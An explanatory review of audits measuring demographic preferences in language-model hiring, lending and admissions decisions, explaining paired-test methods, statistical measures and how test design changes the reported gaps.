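# Interpreting counter-stereotypical preferences found in model bias audits

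## What is a counter-stereotypical preference, and how does an audit measure one?

A bias audit tests whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently. Researchers have run many audits on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because organisations increasingly use these models to help decide whom to interview or hire. The early worry was that a model trained on human writing would pass over women and Black applicants, as human employers have done. Many recent audits instead find that the model favours women over men, or Black candidates over White ones, when the candidates are otherwise identical. Researchers disagree about what causes this preference and whether it is harmful.

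*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides a clear example. The researchers wrote pairs of fictitious job applicants with the same schooling, past employers and age, and gave one a woman's name and the other a man's. They gave each model one profile at a time with a real US job posting, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024, gave the same answer to both applicants in 42,985 of 48,048 pairs. Only the woman got a yes in 3,926 pairs, and only the man did in 1,137. The other 12 models in the study had smaller gender gaps.

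A counter-stereotypical preference is a measured preference for a group that has historically been at a disadvantage in the decision being tested. It is one kind of bias in the statistical sense, meaning a systematic shift in a model's output caused by a group attribute. A shift can be called a bias in this sense whether or not it is wrong.

The method here is a paired test, or correspondence test, which compares a model's decisions on two files that are identical except for the group signal, meaning whatever indicates a person's group. Gao and colleagues used names, but a pronoun, a stated label or a college can also indicate group. The task, wording, group signal and outcome measure together make up the probe, the particular way an audit questions a model.

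An auditor also needs a baseline to call a preference "counter-stereotypical". The baseline can be a social stereotype about who suits the job, the record of what human employers do, or equal treatment. Different baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and readers need to know the employers' record to see why.

### The human tests that auditors copy

The paired test comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a White-sounding name (such as Emily Walsh) and the other a Black-sounding name (such as Lakisha Washington). Employers called back 9.65% of the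 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of experience.

The design allowed for a result in either direction. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that some people expected employers to favour the Black candidate, because they believed affirmative action had produced "reverse discrimination". Employers favoured Black applicants in about 3.5% of the advertisements and White applicants in 8.4%. In the other 88%, employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody.

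In field tests of human employers, researchers send different résumés and randomise the names across them, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. An auditor can send a model the same résumé under two names in separate queries, since nothing carries over from the first to the second. This makes the audit's comparison cleaner, although it covers only one step of hiring.

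Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the method on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues quote this gap as 1.6 points and therefore judge that GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in their audit, exceeded it by favouring White names by 2.12 points. The model's gap is about the same as the published 2.1 points.

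Kline and colleagues found an average gender difference of almost exactly zero, but the difference varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Results vary between experiments, so model auditors often prefer a pooled figure. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, combined 306 experiments from 169 articles, covering more than 900,000 applications. They used the discrimination ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by another's, so 1 means equal treatment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, take their human benchmark from the later, published version of this meta-analysis. In that version, the ratio is 1.04 for women compared with men, 0.68 for Black compared with White applicants,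 and 0.59 for disabled compared with non-disabled applicants.

The human baseline for gender already leans slightly towards women, but not firmly. In the 2021 version, the lean became statistically significant only after Lippens and colleagues removed outlying studies, and they calculated that a new experiment could easily produce a result anywhere from 0.65 to 1.69. The meta-analyses also disagree about the trend. Lippens and colleagues found an advantage for women in experiments that ended between 2002 and 2010 and none afterwards, but this difference faded without the outliers. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), which pools 85 field audits, describes a bias against women that had disappeared by 2009 and then, if anything, slightly reversed in mixed and typically male jobs. In its surveys, both scientists and laypeople overestimated how much bias against women remained, so an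 auditor who relies on common belief for the human baseline will probably get it wrong.

The baseline also depends on the job. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a 2025 review, reports that employers typically favour men for work such as carpentry or truck driving and women for work such as nursing, so a model that prefers a woman for a nursing post is not showing a counter-stereotypical preference. The kind of decision matters too. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) found racial and ethnic discrimination about 15% stronger in hiring than in rental housing, so hiring figures are a poor baseline for a model that screens tenants.

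### Where the baselines disagree

Wang and colleagues tested 20 finished models, the kind people use, on hiring for 177 occupations. The table shows their average results next to the human results.

| Comparison | Human employers | Models | Models against equal treatment | Models against human employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.04 | 1.13 | Women favoured | Same direction, stronger |
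| Black to White | 0.68 | 1.09 | Black candidates favoured | Reversed |
| Disabled to non-disabled | 0.59 | 0.94 | Disabled candidates penalised | Same direction, much weaker |

Only the result for race reverses the pattern found among human employers. The preference for women runs counter to the old stereotype, but employers in recent experiments also favored women, though less strongly than the models do. For disability, the models removed most of the penalty found among employers but still discriminate, so the result can accurately be reported as either progress over human practice or a failure to treat candidates equally.

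The human and model columns are only roughly comparable. The human figures come from many countries and count replies to separate applications, and an employer could accept or reject any number of them. The models had to choose one of two candidates, and each résumé explicitly stated the person's gender, race and disability status. A difference between 1.04 and 1.13 could partly result from how the models were tested. The change of direction on race is harder to explain that way, because Gao and colleagues used names and yes-or-no answers and also found several models that favoured Black applicants.

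### Reading the numbers

To see how the usual measures relate, suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to a model, each with one member from group A and one from group B. The model accepts both members in 440 pairs and rejects both in 460. It accepts only the group A member in 60 pairs and only the group B member in 40.

Group A's acceptance rate is then 500 in 1,000, or 50%, and group B's is 48%. The gap is the difference between these rates in percentage points:

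gap = (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 2 points

The pairs with matching answers cancel out, so only the 100 split pairs affect the gap. The discrimination ratio is 50/48, or about 1.04. Among the split pairs, A wins 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. These numbers all describe the same audit, but a ratio of 1.5 sounds much more alarming than 1.04.

The discrimination ratio also depends on how strict the model is. If it had accepted both applicants in only 40 pairs and rejected both in 860, the rates would be 10% and 8%. The gap would still be 2 points, but the ratio would rise to 1.25. The same pattern appears in experiments with human employers. The gaps of 3.2 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 2.1 points in Kline and colleagues' are fairly similar, but the ratios of Black to White callbacks are 0.67 and 0.92, because employers in the second experiment contacted far more applicants overall.

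Researchers usually take the logarithm of the ratio before averaging or comparing results. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large effects in opposite directions, but they lie at unequal distances from 1. Their natural logarithms are +0.69 and −0.69, and equal treatment, a ratio of 1, becomes zero. The meaning of the sign varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use positive numbers for an advantage to the marginalised group, while Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a preference for Black applicants is a negative gap.

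Could the 60 to 40 split be luck? McNemar's test answers this by treating each split pair as a coin toss. With *b* pairs that favour only A and *c* that favour only B, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (20 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61

The conventional threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the invented audit falls just short. If the auditor ran 10,000 pairs and got 600 against 400, the gap would still be 2 points and the ratio among split pairs would still be 1.5 to 1. But the statistic would be 199²/1,000, or 39.6, and the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance would be below one in a billion. The statistic rises because the auditor has more evidence of the same behaviour.

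Audits of language models can easily collect very large samples, so even a small gap can be statistically significant. In Gao and colleagues' data, a gender gap of 0.18 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B was enough to pass the 5% threshold. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues drew four sets of applicants for each job posting, so they repeated their analysis with whole postings as the unit.

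A small gap can hide many changes in individual answers. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero, but its answer changed with the name in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, nearly 12%. The changes almost cancelled out because 1,382 favoured the White name and 1,421 favoured the Black one. An applicant could still lose an interview because of their name. Some of the changes may reflect particular names more than the groups those names signal.

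Wang and colleagues needed a different calculation, because the two candidates in each of their choices also differed in skills, schooling and experience. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each difference between the candidates contributes to the choice:

log [P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = β × (difference in group) + δ × (differences in qualifications) + λ × (difference in order on the page)

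The left side is the log odds of choosing candidate *i*. In a two-way choice, the odds equal the ratio of the two candidates' selection rates, so β is also a log discrimination ratio. For women, β was 0.119. Its exponential is about 1.13, so in 100 choices between a woman and an otherwise equal man, the models would pick the woman about 53 times.

The 53 to 47 split applies to evenly matched candidates. If a candidate's qualifications already give a 90% chance of selection, the same coefficient raises it only to about 91%. The six-point difference also isn't directly comparable with a gap from a yes-or-no test, because in that test a model can accept both applicants or neither, whereas a forced choice makes it pick one even when they are nearly tied.

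These tests measure something close to what US law calls disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment in those terms. Paired tests are much less suited to finding disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice screens out one group disproportionately without adequate justification. If a model marks down applicants for gaps in employment, and one group has more gaps, a test with identical files will not detect the resulting disparity. An auditor needs data on real applicants to find it. The impact ratio summarises such data by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group.

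### How developers make a model

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which some papers call alignment, then teaches it to follow instructions and norms. Some of the training material comes from raters (also called annotators), who write example answers or judge which of several answers is best. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or prejudiced output. Few companies publish the data they use for this, but the Olmo 3 model family has fully open training data. Wang and colleagues count 110,295 safety examples among the 2,152,112 in one of its post-training sets, about 5%.

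One of the main explanations for counter-stereotypical preferences is the overcorrection hypothesis, which holds that training meant to remove a bias pushed the model past neutrality in the opposite direction. Another is that the model may have learned the raters' own leanings from the answers they wrote and rewarded. Researchers can test whether post-training is responsible at all by giving the same résumés to a base model and its post-trained version, as Wang and colleagues did with ten pairs of models. This comparison can't by itself separate the two explanations, because safety tuning and the raters' judgments both enter during post-training.

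## What have audits of hiring, lending and admissions found?

Most audits of language models have found a preference for women, and many have found one for Black candidates. The gaps are usually no more than a few percentage points. Audits have not found the same preference for older or disabled applicants, and several models have penalised Black men while favouring Black women.

### An early test across 70 decisions

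In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, including job offers, mortgages, parole and organ transplants. A language model drafted 96 scenarios, and the researchers dropped those that were badly formed or in which a "yes" was not clearly good for the person. Each remaining scenario was a paragraph with blanks for age, race and gender. Filling the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts.

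The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds:

*y* = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They preferred log odds because a model that already answers "yes" 95% of the time has almost no room to show a preference in plain percentages. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the average effect of an attribute from the way the effect varies between decisions:

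*y* = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here β contains the average effects of age, race and gender over all 70 decisions, u contains each decision's departures from those averages, and ε is the remaining noise. The comparison person is a 60-year-old White man. Each coefficient is a "discrimination score", with zero meaning equal treatment. If the comparison person has a 50% chance of a "yes", someone with a score of +1 has a 73% chance.

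Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every non-White group over White people. It disfavoured people over 60. The direction of these preferences stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the scenarios as formal bulleted lists, as emotional pleas or with sloppy typing, although the emotional version produced larger scores and the bulleted version smaller ones.

Claude 2.0's racial preferences shrank sharply when prompts used names such as Jalen Washington instead of labels such as "Black male", and its preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The clearest evidence that it favoured Black people therefore comes from prompts that stated their race outright, which few real applications do.

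A discrimination score can also reflect a preference that changes no decision. If the probability of "yes" rises from 80% to 85%, the score is about 0.35, but a user who takes the model's more likely answer gets a "yes" in either case.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences by adding text to the prompt. Two additions worked especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal. The other explained that the personal details appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if they had been deleted. Both cut the average score across seven attributes to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

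Later audits suggest that milder wording has less effect. One of the résumé audits described below added a brief instruction to follow the US employment regulator's guidelines on discrimination, and another added job advertisements with an equal-opportunity statement. Neither addition changed the pattern. Those tests used GPT-3.5, so the model, as well as the wording, could explain the difference.

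### Real applications and invented résumés

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public-records request. Each contained a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, chosen at random. Each model summarised the candidate and gave a hiring rating from 1 to 5.

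All eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Overall, they rated women moderately higher than men, and usually rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reached the same result. Gaebler and colleagues converted the ratings into hiring rates in its supplement, which covers eleven models. The rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when only the top rating counted as a hire.

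The models might have matched the teachers to the district's racially diverse pupils. To test this, the researchers swapped in the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia and ran GPT-3.5 again, and the preferences remained. The audit covers only teaching, where women are common (67% of these applicants), so a preference for women is weaker evidence of a counter-stereotypical preference than the same result would be for engineers.

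An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, examined race and gender together. They assembled about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work history, schooling and skills at random from real résumés, and assigned names at random. Random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, although the résumés are not matched in identical pairs as they would be in a strict paired test. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

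Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. A Black name raised women's scores by 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30, so its average effect was (0.16 − 0.30) / 2, or −0.07, and an audit that looked only at race would have found almost no difference. Women's advantage over men was 0.68 points among Black candidates and 0.22 among White ones.

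GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so these small differences in average score on a 100-point scale came from a minority of résumés whose scores moved by five points. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than otherwise similar White men, White women 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely.

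In the version published in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Hiring probabilities differed by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers report in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men.

### Did the preference reverse after 2023?

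Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of hiring bias changed between model generations. They tested 14 models with the yes-or-no paired test described earlier, using 24,024 Black–White pairs for each model and 48,048 pairs of men and women for 13 of them. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points. "None" means the gap was not statistically significant.

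| Model | "Yes" rate in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18* |
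| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | Black, 0.40* | No result |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | Black, 0.37* | None (0.03) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | None (0.35) | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | None (0.16) | Women, 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | None (0.16) | Women, 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | None (0.14) | None (0.11) |

The asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter threshold.

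Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White names. Ten of the 12 with gender results favoured women. The 13 models come from eight developers, so the pattern does not depend on one company's methods.

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, came closest to equal treatment. In its split pairs, it favoured the White name 871 times and the Black name 904 times. Gao and colleagues see a progression in OpenAI's models from favouring White names (GPT-3.5-turbo), through favouring Black names (GPT-4o-mini), to neutrality (GPT-5.4-mini), and suggest that training has matured. The other developers' models do not show this progression. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

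The earlier end of the supposed reversal is weaker still, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and non-White people in Tamkin and colleagues' test. Other audits of GPT-3.5 itself disagree with Gao and colleagues' result:

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Outcome measure | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | White names ahead by 2.12 percentage points |
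| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 score points | Black women ahead of White women, Black men behind White men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women ahead | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates ahead |

A fourth audit, JobFair, used real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. According to the summary in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all the industries tested. GPT-3.5 has therefore favoured women in three audits and men in one.

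Part of the disagreement could come from how selective each test was. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of Gao and colleagues' profiles, so a name could change the decision only for candidates near the bottom of the range. About 35% of candidates passed An and colleagues' hiring cutoff, so their hiring figures depend on stronger candidates. A model could favour men near one cutoff and women near another. But An and colleagues' average scores, which cover the whole range, also favoured women.

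The studies may also have used different snapshots, which are dated releases of a model. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues name none. Audits of the same snapshot can still disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial biases, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

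The evidence for a reversal is therefore poor on gender and mixed on race. Gao and colleagues have better support for their finding that newer models tend to favour Black names and women in this test.

Gao and colleagues also report that the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common cause. This finding also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. In their figures, the correlation across the 13 models with both results is about 0.3, but it drops to about −0.1 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no detectable racial preference, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women.

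GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same prompt and postings. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each gap compares profiles within one test, so the difference doesn't necessarily change the gap's direction, but it makes this model's results hard to interpret.

### Loans and university places

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the search to loan approvals and university admissions. They looked for attributes that change a model's decision but that the model does not cite as a reason in its written reasoning. In their automated method, one language model reads 30 sample applications for a task and suggests attributes that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. A language model then rewrites each application in two versions, one with more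 of the attribute and one with less. The researchers compare the decisions with McNemar's test, the test for split pairs introduced earlier, and discard any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

One audit tested seven models on 1,336 hiring inputs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It counted 22 significant gender findings, all favouring women, and 21 findings on race or ethnicity, all favouring the minority group. The gender gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points and the racial gaps from 2.0 to 6.0.

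The 22 and 21 findings are not independent, because the method often tests the same preference in several ways. For example, four of the gender findings in hiring come from Claude Sonnet 4, with rewrites that signalled gender in different ways. Counting each model only once per task leaves 13 gender results and 11 racial ones, out of a possible 21 each, all still in the same direction.

The method discards preferences that a model openly explains, so a model with no reported bias may still have treated the groups unequally. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in admissions, but it frequently discussed applicants' backgrounds and sometimes counted them as a merit, writing that an applicant "adds diversity value".

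Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The automatic rewrites can change more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this kind of problem, but some faulty rewrites probably remained. In one example, the rewriting model gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. The researchers warn that such confounds could affect even the apparent direction of a bias, though they doubt confounds alone could produce the same direction across so many inputs and models. Only 67% of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The hiring test used a single job, software engineering, so it cannot show whether the same models would prefer women as nurses or chief executives.

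Results from other work on lending conflict with this. Bowen and colleagues varied the race and credit scores in real mortgage applications. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear preference in either direction. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and emergency medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after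 correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models favored Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often (95% interval for the gap, −0.5 to +0.2).

The study used only 12 base profiles in each field, so it provides little evidence about unusual applications. Still, its interval for hiring is narrow enough that gaps as large as most of those in Gao and colleagues' study are unlikely for these models, prompts and profiles taken together. Audits of lending have found preferences for minority applicants, preferences against Black applicants, and no preference in either direction, so the hiring results can't be assumed to apply to loans. The evidence on admissions comes almost entirely from Arcuschin and colleagues' synthetic applications.

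### Who gains, and by how much?

The preference for women is the most consistent result. It appears in Claude 2.0, in tests using real teaching applications and invented résumés, and in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested. Rozado's *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also reports it in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions. Results usually favour Black candidates too, but there are more exceptions, and the results depend more on how the audit indicates the candidate's race.

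Black men are the hardest group to assess, because most audits average them with Black women. Tamkin and colleagues did not examine combinations of race and gender. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations but published only the overall gaps. A model that strongly favoured Black women could favour Black names on average while still penalising Black men, so An and colleagues' finding is compatible with many of the others. It also has some support from tests of language models that retrieve matching documents. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) used such models to simulate résumé screening and found significant discrimination in some of them, especially against Black men.

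Older and disabled applicants are exceptions to the pattern of models favouring groups that employers have treated badly. Claude 2.0 disfavoured people over 60. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten newer open models to choose between two applicants in each of 76 occupations, and signalled age through the graduation date. The finished models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to choose an applicant over 45 rather than one under 35, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. The main evidence on disability is the penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

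Most of the measured gaps are small. Among the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study, the median gap, counting gaps in either direction, was about 0.6 percentage points for both race and gender. That is a net difference of about six decisions in 1,000 pairs. Employers in Kline and colleagues' study favoured White names by 2.1 points, and only Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by more than that. Claude 3 Haiku is an outlier, favouring women by 5.8 points.

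A small gap can still affect many people if employers rely on the same few models. In VoxDev, An and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5's gaps could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. They applied one model's results at a single cutoff to the national labour force, so the numbers are best read as illustrating scale.

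## How does the design of a decision test change the result?

Two audits can test the same model on the same kind of decision and still report different gaps between demographic groups. Researchers choose how many candidates to show the model at once, how much to tell it about the employer, how to word the job advert and what kind of answer to require. Most of these choices change the size of a preference for women or Black candidates, and a few reverse it.

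### One candidate at a time, or two side by side

Rozado (2026) tested 22 models both ways in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Language models wrote ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, and Rozado added randomly chosen names. In the comparison test, a model read a job description and two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and said which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so a stronger résumé helped men and women equally often. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and the preference was statistically significant for every model.

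In the rating test, the models scored the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The preference shrank so much that an audit of any one model would probably have missed it.

A forced choice magnifies small leanings because it records only who won, and not by how much. Suppose a model's assessments of two candidates differ by an amount that varies from pair to pair, with standard deviation *s*, and that the model also gives every woman a small bonus, *g*. If the researcher swaps the names as Rozado did, the chance that the woman wins is

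P(woman) = Φ(*g* / *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Take a bonus of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. If *s* is 1 point, the woman wins 54% of the time. If the candidates are more alike and *s* is 0.2, she wins 69% of the time, and at 0.05 she wins 98%. Separate ratings would show the same gap of 0.1 points in all three cases.

A tie-break rule can have the same effect. If a model decided 86% of pairs on the résumés and chose the woman in the other 14%, where it found no difference between the candidates, women would win 57% of the time, almost exactly Rozado's figure. Such a rule might not show up in whole-number ratings, because both candidates would get the same score, such as an 8.

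Rozado's two results fit this explanation fairly well. If the models had chosen by comparing scores like the ones they gave in the rating test, a shift of 0.09 standard deviations would have given women only about 53% of the choices. The extra four percentage points women received seem to come from the comparison itself.

The effect of résumé order and other small details also suggests that many of the choices were close to ties, with little else to separate the candidates. The models picked the candidate listed first in 63.5% of decisions, about twice as far from an even split as the gender result. Of the 22 models, 21 leaned towards the first candidate. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Adding pronouns to one candidate's name, whether "he/him" or "she/her", raised that candidate's share to 53.0%.

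The preference for women would still affect some applicants. Rozado points out that employers often choose between very similar finalists, a situation his test resembles. But the 56.9% figure applies to close contests, and it would probably be nearer to 50% among candidates whose qualifications clearly differ.

### Choosing someone for a benefit or a harm

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) used the same swapping method to test 20 models on 24 kinds of decision. Half of the decisions gave the chosen person a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and half imposed a harm, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. The models chose women for 56.4% of the benefits and 48.7% of the harms.

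If the models had spared women from harms as strongly as they favoured them for benefits, women would have received about 43.6% of the harms. Instead, the preference nearly disappeared, though it still slightly favoured women. The difference was statistically significant in only one harmful decision, relationship disputes, where the models blamed the man more often.

The near-parity between genders in the harmful decisions may be due more to the candidates' files than to fairness in the model. The tendency to pick the first candidate was also weak or absent in these decisions. Both this tendency and the gender gap would shrink if the files gave the model clearer reasons to choose one person over the other. The beneficial decisions show a similar pattern. The two without a significant gender gap were medical triage and organ transplants, where one patient's need may have been plainly more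 urgent.

How the files indicated gender also affected the result. These files stated each person's gender and gave a matching name. When Rozado removed the stated gender and left the names, women's share of the benefits fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. In his résumé study, adding a stated gender to the names raised women's share from 56.9% to 58.9%.

Race had much less effect. Most models showed no significant racial preference in either kind of decision. When all the models were pooled, White people were at a very slight disadvantage in the beneficial decisions, but this disappeared when only names indicated race. Claude 2.0's racial preferences had similarly shrunk when names replaced labels.

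Forced comparisons also produce stronger preferences on subjects other than gender and race. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences clustered around neutral when they rated each letter separately, and were generally more spread out when they compared two letters directly. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed the results even more on most of the values tested.

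### Forced choices between lives

Forced choices also lie behind widely quoted claims that language models value some people's lives more than others'. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten lives in Nigeria. From many such choices, they estimated a utility, or degree of preference, for each outcome. They then fitted a logarithmic curve for each group X, where *N* is the number of lives:

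U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The "exchange rate" between two groups is the ratio of lives at which the two utilities are equal. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

The logarithm can turn a modest preference into an enormous exchange rate. If two groups' curves have the same slope *a*, the rate is

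exp[(difference in *b*) / *a*]

With a difference of 1 and a slope of 1, one life from the favoured group is worth 2.7 from the other. With the same difference and a slope of 0.25, it is worth about 55. A low slope means that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, so an exchange rate of 55 doesn't show that the model would sacrifice 55 people to save one.

Later informal replications applied the method to race and sex. GPT-5's choices implied that White lives were worth about a twentieth of other lives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied that they were worth about an eighth of Black lives. The models also chose to save women over men, although Grok 4 Fast treated all groups almost equally. These are by far the largest counter-stereotypical preferences reported, and they are hardly comparable to the gaps of a few percentage points in hiring audits.

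The rates also depend heavily on wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant and put "illegal aliens" near the bottom, though the two phrases describe the same people. Critics noted that the original prompt did not present the two outcomes as mutually exclusive. When one critic rewrote the prompt, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The rates also move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering.

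Khan and colleagues directly tested the effect of forced choice, using GPT-4o and the 11 countries from the original experiment. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries' lives above others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. They averaged the model's answers and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment reproduces the ranking but not the size of the differences.

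GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer and still lean one way when it has to choose. The forced answer is the relevant one for an employer with one vacancy. But a result that disappears when the model can call a tie is poor evidence that it values one life as much as many others.

### Adding the details of a real vacancy

Many audits give the model little more than a résumé and a job title. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied the effect of making the prompt more like a real hiring task. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, indicated race and gender through names and pronouns, and asked the model to answer yes or no to interviewing each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One instruction expressly prohibited discrimination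 in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

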